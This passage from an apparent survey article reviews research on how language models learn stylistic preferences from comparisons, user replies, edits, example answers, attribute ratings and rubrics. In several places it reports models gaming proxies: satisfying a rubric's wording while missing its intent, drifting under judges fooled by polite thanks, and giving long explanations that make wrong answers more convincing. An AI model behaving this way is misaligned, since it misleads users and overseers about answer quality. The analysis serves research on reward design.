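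Five language models did better when asked to rate the same summaries, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56. These figures come from the best of three prompts, so they may be slightly too high. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found that measures based on language models matched human ratings better than formulas did across five datasets.

A readability formula may not measure what readers mean by readability. Panigrahi and August watched 16 people, mostly from research backgrounds, use a slider to make a chatbot's explanations of unfamiliar science simpler or more complex. When they moved it towards simpler, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter text. The formula partly captures jargon, but not the amount of information or the length of the text. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar gap in the PRISM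 dataset, where 1,396 people said which qualities mattered to them before rating chatbots' answers. People who valued a quality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on measurable features meant to represent it.

*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared articles correcting false claims about COVID-19, some by professional fact-checkers and some by language models. The models' articles scored as harder to read on readability formulas. But when 99 people compared articles of similar length without knowing that AI had written any of them, about 62% preferred the models' articles for clarity, and about as many for completeness and persuasiveness. They mentioned the focused presentation and neutral tone. Because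 the articles were not rewrites of one text, the content may also have influenced their choices.

### Liking, confidence and comprehension

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, measured comprehension directly with 4,563 people and 31 passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The researchers used a version of Gemini to simplify each passage, aiming to keep all its information. They randomly assigned people to read the original, the simplified version or both, then asked two five-option multiple-choice questions about each passage.

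When people could look back at the text, simplification raised correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. Gains were modest in most subject areas, but the rate for medical research rose by 14.6 points. The overall improvement was about the same when people had to answer from memory. People's dislike of jargon may therefore match their interests, since they rejected it in the matched pairs and understood more when Gemini replaced or explained it. A reward model whose scores don't depend on jargon would capture neither the preference nor the gain in understanding.

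The simplified passages didn't always have the same content as the originals, though. In a passage on lung disease, Gemini added that "immunomodulatory factors" are substances that control the immune system. Part of the gain may therefore come from added explanations. The experiment also left the layout unchanged, so it didn't test whether headings or lists help.

After reading the simplified text, people also felt more confident about their answers and found the task easier. Confidence rose significantly in nearly every subject, including some where accuracy barely improved. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for a test of comprehension. Similarly, if annotators choose the text that feels easier, they would favour simplification about as much where it hardly helps comprehension as where it helps a great deal.

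Longer explanations can also raise confidence without helping readers judge an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People trusted the answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and those with only a statement least.

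The long explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the chance that a participant was more confident in the right one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where guessing would give 0.5. The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so length wasn't the only difference. But most participants knew too little about the subjects to check that reasoning, and the same is often true of annotators. If annotators prefer answers they trust, they may reward explanations that make wrong answers more convincing.

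People were also much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording matched the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and found that people in those cases were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training that discourages hedging could therefore remove information that readers can use.

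For practical instructions, the test is whether people can complete the task. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people multi-step mathematics and trivia questions, along with a calculator or a search engine. For each question, participants said which of two plans written by language models they thought would help them more, then followed one assigned at random. The researchers measured how accurately and quickly people solved the question with each plan, adjusting for differences in skill.

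The plan people preferred was barely more likely than the other to be the more helpful one. Predictions of which plan helped more were correct less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, whether they were based on people's choices, the choices of seven AI models or an AI agent's own success with the plans. Individual taste didn't explain this, because people did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen.

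Shorter plans were more popular, whereas longer answers win votes on Arena. But brevity didn't predict success. The plans also differed in strategy and level of detail, so we can't tell from this experiment whether shortening a particular plan would make it better or worse. Balepur and colleagues examined all 129 cases in which people had preferred the less helpful plan. They concluded that people had overlooked flaws, liked steps that looked good on the surface, or avoided methods they didn't know.

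## Signals left by users: replies, edits, copies and ratings

Participants in these experiments knew they were judging answers. People using a chatbot for their own work usually just want to finish it, but their next messages, edits and clicks still give some idea of what they thought of the answer.

A signal that a user gives without being asked is called implicit feedback, which is easy to confuse with an implicit preference. A user who replies "shorter, please" gives implicit feedback, because nobody asked for feedback, but states the preference directly. Clicking a thumbs-up button gives explicit feedback without saying why. In both cases, the preference stays implicit in training unless the developer turns it into a written criterion.

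### What each signal can mean

| Signal | What it may reveal about style | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | The answer was too technical or in the wrong format | The model misunderstood, or the first request was unclear |
| Complaint | The user disliked the length or tone | The answer was wrong or incomplete |
| Edit | The user prefers other wording or another layout | The user corrected a fact or added one |
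| Copy | The layout suits the place where the user will paste it | The task requires copying, as with code |
| Regenerated answer | The user disliked how the answer was put | The answer contained an error, or the user wanted another idea |
| Thumbs-up | The user liked the tone or layout | The answer was correct, or it agreed with the user |

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in training GPT-4o, but a developer can learn little from a thumbs-up about why the user gave it. Developers can learn more from a request for a revision, because the user says what to change. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) collected about 12,300 such requests from WildChat, a public set of conversations with ChatGPT models, and had eight language models try to predict them from the preceding conversation.

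With five guesses per request, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 57% of the time when the request contained no new information, as when the user wanted the text shortened, corrected or translated. It succeeded only 18% of the time when the user added something new. For example, after the chatbot polished an email asking for a training session, one user wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's Monday meeting.

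The reported success rates imply that roughly a quarter of the requests added new information. These requests reveal little about the style of the first answer, since no change of style would have supplied the missing fact. The other requests aren't all about style either, because Kikuta groups shortening a text with correcting an error.

### Complaints in chat logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied replies in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena. They counted praise as positive feedback and four kinds of reply as negative: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out.

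In one study, researchers hand-labelled every user reply in just over 100 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 43 of the 74 users' second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Most of the feedback was negative, but satisfied users may stop writing, so the long conversations may mostly be ones in which something still needed fixing. The feedback therefore doesn't show that most answers were bad.

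To find feedback in more conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini some examples and asked it to label each reply. Judged against the researchers' own labels, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Any training set built this way is therefore noisy.

The requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked chatbots for answering requests they should have refused. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on negative feedback.

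They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the original answer and the complaint. For comparison, it also answered randomly chosen requests. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are on average more than five times as long. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

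| New answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, the one that used the complaints gave the best results on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the same pattern, except that Mistral did no better on MT-Bench.

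Liu and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. Complaints may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Or, because users already state clearly what they want in WildBench's long questions, a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those instructions less closely. Suppose a user asks how long eggs keep and then asks for the answer as a table. A model trained to give the table in response to the first question learns to add a table nobody has asked for. The table may do no harm when the user leaves the format open, but a user who makes a detailed request may have ruled it out.

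The new answers may also just have been worse. On WildChat, a reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher than the one written without it only 44% of the time, even when the reward model was given the complaint.

The study doesn't separate complaints about style from other complaints. One of its examples is a request to label the y-axis of a plot, which is about missing content. The result therefore can't show whether learning only from complaints about length or tone would work better.

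### Why silence is not dislike

Most of these signals are missing for most answers. A user may read an answer, like it and leave without copying it. If training treats every uncopied answer as disliked, the reward model learns to predict which answers people copy rather than which ones they like.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two:

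> copy = liking × action

Each variable is 0 or 1, so a user copies an answer only if they like it and act on it. If they don't copy it, they may have disliked it, or liked it without acting.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers as lists and 100 as paragraphs, and users like 60 of each. They copy half the lists they like, because lists are easy to paste into a document, but only a tenth of the paragraphs they like:

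| | Lists | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 60 | 60 |
| Copied | 30 | 6 |
| Not copied | 70 | 94 |
| Liked but not copied | 30 | 54 |
| Chance that an uncopied answer was liked | 43% | 57% |

A reward model that counts silence as dislike would conclude that users like 30% of lists and 6% of paragraphs. The correction counts each uncopied answer as partly liked. If y is the chance that a user likes the answer and t the chance that they act, then

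> P(liked, given no copy) = y × (1 − t) / (1 − y × t)

Suppose users like 60 of 100 lists and 60 of 100 paragraphs, but copy half of the lists they like, a tenth of the paragraphs they like, and nothing they dislike. Counting only copies, 30 against 6, would suggest that they prefer lists. To correct for this, each uncopied response can be weighted by the probability that the user liked it. For lists, that probability is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 43%, and adding 43% of the 70 uncopied lists to the 30 copied ones gives 60. For paragraphs, it is 57%, and adding 57% of the 94 uncopied paragraphs to the 6 copied ones also gives 60, so the apparent preference for lists disappears.

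In practice, nobody knows the chance that a user likes an answer or the chance that they copy an answer they like. The method trains an estimator for each, uses both to estimate the probability that the user liked each uncopied answer, and then updates the estimators. Wang and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased if those probabilities are correct, but copies alone can't guarantee that they are. For example, six copies per 100 answers fit a 60% chance of liking an answer and a 10% chance of copying a liked answer, but they also fit 10% and 60%. If a layout makes people more likely both to like an answer and to copy the answers they like, the method needs other information to tell the two effects apart.

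In their experiments, Wang and colleagues hid the known ratings in existing datasets and used them to simulate copies, varying the probability that a user would act. On HelpSteer, their reward model explained 31% of the variation in helpfulness, compared with 12% for one that treated the absence of a copy as dislike. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 52% and 15%. The ratings measured helpfulness, overall quality and harm, and the chatbots trained with the reward models were tested only on safety. The experiments therefore support the correction in general, but they don't show how much real copying distorts preferences for style.

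### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from a user's reply without first classifying it as praise or complaint. They calculate the probability that the model gives to each token of the original answer, first from the conversation up to that point, and then with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal is

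> signal = ln(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Suppose the model opens an email with "Hey" and the user asks for a formal rewrite. If the probability of "Hey" falls from 30% to 3% when this request is added to the model's context, the signal is ln(0.1), or −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to open similar emails that way. In a real example, "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" all had strongly negative signals. When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the signals stayed close to zero.

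The researchers trained several small models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on length-corrected AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. With randomly chosen WildChat conversations, the gains were smaller, and performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly.

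The IFEval result suggests that learning from users' replies doesn't have to make a model worse at following instructions, as the second explanation for the losses on WildBench proposed. But Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't use WildBench, and they trained different models in a different way, so the two studies don't directly conflict. Their benchmarks also mix style with content, so it's unclear which of the two produced the gains.

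In a separate experiment, almost entirely about style, a language model played a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. The model that played the user also judged the summaries, so the win rates show adaptation to that model's idea of a casual style.

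Real requests are harder to interpret. Someone who asks for a formal version of an email may want it for a particular recipient and have no objection to "Hey" in other emails. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method would still treat the first draft as too informal.

### Decay in a model that learns on the job

Errors in reading feedback can accumulate if a model keeps training on its own work. Kongsilp (2026) studied this in *Learning through Discernment*, using 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Each day, a small language model worked on tasks such as buying products in an online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

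When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's shopping score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts using what the user said, its score peaked at about 52 on day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to judge the users' reactions. One version of this judge scored polite thanks as success. It gave the top score when a simulated shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Three of the five models trained with this judge largely stopped completing purchases after the first night, having trained on one to three such failures.

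A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five models scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but 9 to 22 on day 60, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models whose judge was given the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts caused the decline.

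In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking or order. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures.

All these results are about completing tasks, not about style. Users can see when an answer is too long or too chatty, so feedback on style should be less distorted by outcomes they can't see. Politeness could still mislead a judge, since people may also thank a chatbot for an answer they found tiresome to read.

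### Learning from edits

An edit gives a developer both the text that the user rejected and the text that the user wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) measures an edit by the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the chatbot's draft into the user's version. Its framework, PRELUDE, aims to reduce the total amount of editing over time by inferring a description of the user's taste.

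After a user makes a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores this description with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The model doesn't change, and the user can read and correct the description.

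The size of an edit doesn't show whether the user was changing style or correcting a fact. Changing "refrigerator" to "fridge" in an answer about eggs replaces one word, and so does changing "month" to "week" in a draft that gives a dangerously long storage time.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 played the user and edited 200 summaries or emails according to hidden preferences. These were almost entirely about style and depended on the kind of document. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia articles and questions and answers for film reviews. The best versions of the method reduced the total amount of editing from 48,269 to 32,974 tokens for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. With two simpler methods that inferred a single set of preferences for all documents, the summaries needed more editing than with no learning, so the inferred style has to depend on the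 context.

Fewer edits don't prove that the description is right. The version that needed the least editing on emails inferred a description closest to the correct one only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit some of the summaries, but told them which preferences to apply, so the test didn't involve their own tastes.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use the same tasks but train the model's weights instead of writing a description. An edited text can serve as an example to imitate, as the preferred answer in a pair with the original draft, or as a source of costs for reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the first two uses. Some simulated users edited the draft to satisfy all their preferences, while others fixed only a few at a time. The table gives the later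 editing cost for summaries, relative to the length of the model's answer:

| Training | Data from complete edits | Data from partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO on pairs of edited text and draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitating edited text works poorly when the edits are partial, because the model also learns to copy whatever the user left unfixed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of drafts and edits, and requires only that the edited text be better than the draft, not ideal. However, DPO often made the model repeat itself. Combining it with imitation worked much better than DPO alone on summaries, but on emails DPO alone did at least as well.

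These experiments, like the earlier ones, mostly measure adaptation to style, because the simulated users edited to satisfy a list of mainly stylistic preferences. Real users also correct mistakes and add facts, and neither method has a step for distinguishing those edits from style changes. A PRELUDE user might notice in the written description that the two had been confused. Misra and colleagues' training produces no such description, so a developer would have to look for the confusion in the model's answers.

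## Examples, ratings and rubrics as training signals

A user's edited text can train a model without any comparison, because the model can simply imitate it. Developers have several alternatives to asking which of two answers is better, and these differ in how much of the desired style someone has put into words:

| Signal | What developers collect | What training makes more likely | Does anyone name the style? |
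|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Prompts with good answers | The wording of the examples | No |
| Existing text | Forum posts, reviews and web pages | Answers that a reward model scores highly when it can consult the text | No |
| Attribute ratings | Scores for qualities such as verbosity | Answers with the requested or highest scores | Yes, in a word and a short definition |
| Rubrics | Lists of criteria | Answers that meet more of the criteria | Yes, in sentences |

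### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers has the simplest objective. For each example, training minimises

> loss = −(sum of ln P(each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it))

The sum doesn't distinguish style from content. A model learns to reproduce the greeting at the top of an example the same way it learns the storage time for eggs.

Very few examples are enough to change a model's manner. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. They wanted varied requests but answers in one consistent style. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote another 200 themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person.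 These filters are written rules about length and voice, but the training data contained only the answers that passed them, not the rules themselves.

People then compared the model's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches format and manner. But people still preferred GPT-4's answer more often than not, and some of the model's success may have come from raters liking the style it had learned.

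Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the claim more directly. They had a chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower often set up a style or a refusal, such as "Thank", "However" and the "1" that begins a list.

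This comparison favors the base model because it always continues from text the chat model has written. A few tokens can also decide the content of an answer, as when a model writes "sorry" instead of starting to help.

The researchers then tried to produce the chat style without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example answers in front of the user's question. The examples restate the question in an engaging way, list numbered points where that suits the question, and end with a summary. OpenAI models scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

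| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Average of all six | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.33 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.47 | 247 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.74 | 171 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.50 | 4.54 | 4.67 | 258 |

The larger base model, given three examples in its prompt, scored slightly better than Meta's chat-trained version. Lin and colleagues still expect that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may need training.

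The factuality scores are harder to interpret. URIAL raised the smaller model's score by 0.6 over plain examples without changing its weights. The longer answers may have contained more correct facts, or the judge may have rated answers as more accurate because they were better organised.

People can mistake a convincing style for a correct answer. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet the training didn't improve the models on tests of general knowledge, factual questions or coding, and sometimes made them worse. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, an imitation model copied ChatGPT's format of an overview, a list and a closing summary,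 but its explanation was completely wrong.

Imitation worked much better when the examples covered the ability being tested. About 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual benchmark brought a model's accuracy on that benchmark close to ChatGPT's. Coverage may explain why style transfers so easily, since every example shows the style but only a few contain any particular fact.

The claim about format is still influential. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of it as a dominant view. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had defined it precisely, and propose this measure:

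> complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a chosen score

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's weights. The claim is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The base models in the study solved 2.6% to 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%.

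The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed longer programs to reach its highest scores, about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for following instructions. After the developers' full training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, though that training had included material for both tests. The best mathematics score of another model, SmolLM3, also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower test, counting knowledge as superficial only if a model can use it after retraining its output layer alone. Mathematical reasoning fails this test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict retraining to the output layer, and found shorter programs that scored higher.

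Their version of the claim is better supported than the original, but it is no longer specifically about style. A small amount of information can bring out a model's mathematical ability as well as a layout, so the fact that fine-tuning needs little data doesn't show that it teaches only style.

For a developer who cares about style, the main weakness of example answers is that they don't show which features were intended. If all the examples about food happen to use bullet points, the model has no rejected answer to suggest that a paragraph would have been just as good. A thousand examples can set a model's style, so an accidental pattern in them can become part of that style.

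### Text that people wrote for other readers

Writing example answers is expensive, but the web is full of text in which people explain things to one another. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, turn such text into preference data. Their method, PUGC, has four steps:

1. A language model reads a text and writes a question that a reader might have had. It discards the question if the text doesn't contain enough information to answer it.
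2. The model in training writes several answers to the question without seeing the text.
3. A reward model scores the answers, using the text as a reference answer.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a pair for DPO.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on pairs made this way from 60,000 texts, scored 35.93% on length-corrected AlpacaEval, compared with 26.56% with UltraFeedback prompts and no reference text for the reward model. With a less developed starting model, the score rose only from 15.60% to 17.57%. In a separate check on 202 pairs, the reference text raised the reward model's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo by about 8 percentage points, so part of the benefit probably came from better scoring, not only from different prompts.

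Tan and colleagues call what they extract "implicit preferences", but the person who wrote the text never saw the model's answers. A post about boiling eggs shows what its writer thought worth saying, and perhaps how the writer likes to explain things. It doesn't show that any reader preferred that style, or that the writer would want a chatbot to use it. The reward model could score an answer on how well it matches the post's facts, its style or both. The AlpacaEval gain doesn't show which of these improved, though a reference text seems more likely to help with facts.

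The method's clearest style preference, for shorter answers, comes from a tie-breaking rule that the researchers wrote themselves. When several answers tie for the highest score, the shortest becomes the preferred answer, and when several tie for the lowest, the longest becomes the rejected one. This rule may help explain why the trained model's answers were slightly shorter than those of the model trained on UltraFeedback prompts.

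### Ratings of named qualities

If annotators score verbosity separately from helpfulness, a developer can decide how much each should count. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 37,120 answers that annotators had scored from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Under the guidelines, a complex answer used sophisticated language, and a verbose one used more words than it needed to make its point.

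They used the scores in a method called SteerLM. First, a model learns to predict the five scores from an answer. It then scores the answers in another dataset, and a second model learns to write each answer when given the prompt and the scores:

> maximise ln P(answer, given the prompt and the answer's scores)

During training, the scores describe the answer the model is learning to reproduce. Afterwards, a developer or user can set the scores to request a particular kind of answer. Raising the verbosity setting increased the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity setting had a much smaller measured effect, increasing the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 8.5 to 9.1.

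Someone still has to choose the settings. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers normally set all five qualities, including verbosity, to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used training answers about three times as long as those used in 2023, and reports better results with verbosity and complexity set to 2. Anyone with access to the settings could read the preferred length as a number and change it.

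Developers can also combine the predicted scores into a reward. For reinforcement learning and one of their DPO runs, Wang and colleagues used

> reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark for reward models. Verbosity and complexity have no weight. After reinforcement learning with this reward, a Llama 3 70B model's score on MT-Bench rose slightly, from 7.96 to 8.13, while its average answer shortened from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 56%.

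Length can influence the reward even when verbosity has no weight, if annotators rate longer answers as more helpful. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in the first dataset but only 0.06 in the second, so the second gave the reward model little of this preference to learn. Style can also affect the reward through the coherence score. The original guidelines for coherence asked for a consistent writing style and no repetition, so the weight on coherence may penalise padding.

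The main weakness of these ratings is that people agree less about style than about helpfulness. In HelpSteer2, after the researchers removed about half of all annotations, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Poolwise* (2026) later estimated the reliability of a single annotator's scores, compared with the others', at 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.44 for verbosity and 0.26 for coherence. Low figures for coherence are partly expected, because nearly all the answers were coherent and the scores varied little.

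Verbosity is also less objective than a word count. Annotators following the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) consider what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct and an answer that restates the question and gives a reason is verbose. An annotator who likes explanations may not consider the second answer verbose.

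Developers can instead tell annotators to ignore style, but it is hard to check whether annotators do so. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that only 5.9% of annotators' written reasons mentioned stylistic factors from a list that included politeness and empathy. The paper attributes this to its instructions to focus on substance. But those instructions also give annotators a reason to cite substance even when style affected their choices.

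### Written rubrics

A rubric spells out what a good answer should do. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum, which *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

> score = sum over criteria of (weight × 1 if the answer meets the criterion, or 0 if it doesn't)

The weights add up to 1. A rubric for the eggs question might look like this:

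| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the eggs keep for about a week | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises refrigerating them within two hours | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Does not open with praise for the user | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.8** |

The criterion about praise has the lowest weight, but it alone determines which of these answers training favours.

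In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) identify two general problems with adding up rubric points. The weights express how much each criterion should matter, not how well it separates the answers the model is currently writing. Answers that meet different criteria can also get the same total. They instead treat the criteria like exam questions and estimate an answer's overall quality from the pattern of passes and failures. Across four tests, a small model trained this way scored an average of 1.7 points higher on meeting the criteria than one trained with GRPO.

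The method assumes that all the criteria are signs of the same underlying quality. Style criteria can violate this assumption, because an answer that gains a point for detail may lose one for brevity without being better or worse overall.

Language models often write the criteria as well as apply them. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes 5 to 10 criteria for each request, and its instructions list clarity, tone, empathy and formatting among the possible subjects. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) turns preference data into general criteria. One begins, "Prioritize clarity, conciseness, and clear structure to improve readability and directness." It recommends headings, numbered steps or bullets, but warns against "excessive formatting". The judge has to decide how many headings are excessive, and its own style preferences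 may affect that decision.

*CARE* (2026) tries to leave judges less room for interpretation. Its instructions for writing criteria rule out vague words such as "appropriate", "unnecessary" and "good", and require yes-or-no questions. For example, a criterion should refer to "unsolicited moral disclaimers unrelated to the task" rather than unnecessary disclaimers. This wording is clearer, though two judges could still disagree about whether a warning is related to the task.

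A developer can also write down which features should not earn credit. A judge's instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026) include: "Require substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap." The instruction makes the developer's intention clear but doesn't show that the judge follows it.

*Autorubric* (2026), a separate framework from *Auto-Rubric*, used rubrics to train a model with 4 billion parameters for 50 steps. It used 402 requests with complex instructions, each with about seven criteria written or checked by experts. A Gemini model judged the answers, at a total cost of about $12. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved the most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. Since format is easier for a model to change than content, a rising total score can mean that an answer matches the requested format more closely without being more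 accurate. A check with a second judge pointed in the same direction but was inconclusive.

### Putting a preference into words

Written criteria, like written principles, are useful mainly because people can object to them. *ComPASS* (2026), a project on chatbots for social support, rates "fluency" on a scale from 1 to 5. To score 5, an answer must be "highly engaging and anthropomorphic" and feel like a conversation with a sincere friend. Correct but overly formal language scores 3. Anyone who reads the description can see that the scale rewards warmth as well as grammar, though its label suggests only grammar.

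Written criteria can also include exceptions. A developer can ask for numbered steps in recipes and prose in condolences without collecting the comparisons a model would need to infer the difference. If the rule is wrong, the developer can edit a sentence and train again instead of relabelling the data.

Some preferences are lost when they are written as a rubric. A reader may recognise a natural rhythm without being able to describe it, and a rubric can include only what someone has described. A yes-or-no criterion also loses differences of degree, so an answer with one unnecessary heading fails just as one with ten does. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity and level of detail of a rubric's wording also affect training.

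A model can also satisfy the wording of a rubric while missing its intention. If the rubric forbids opening with praise for the user, training may favour answers that put the praise in the second sentence. A person comparing the two versions might dislike both, but a judge applying the rubric would fail only the one that opens with praise. Rubrics can miss whatever their writer did not anticipate, and comparisons can reward features that nobody meant to reward. Developers can therefore use each to check the other, for example by asking people to compare answers that receive the same rubric score.

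### Learning one person's style

A single rubric or weighted sum gives everyone the same compromise. Movva and colleagues measured how much annotators' preferences differ by letting the weight on a feature in their regression vary by annotator, assuming that the weights are normally distributed around a shared average. In the Community Alignment dataset, the weight on paragraphs instead of lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The second most variable weight, on whether requested drafts came as prose or as an outline or template, had a standard deviation of 0.22. An estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists.

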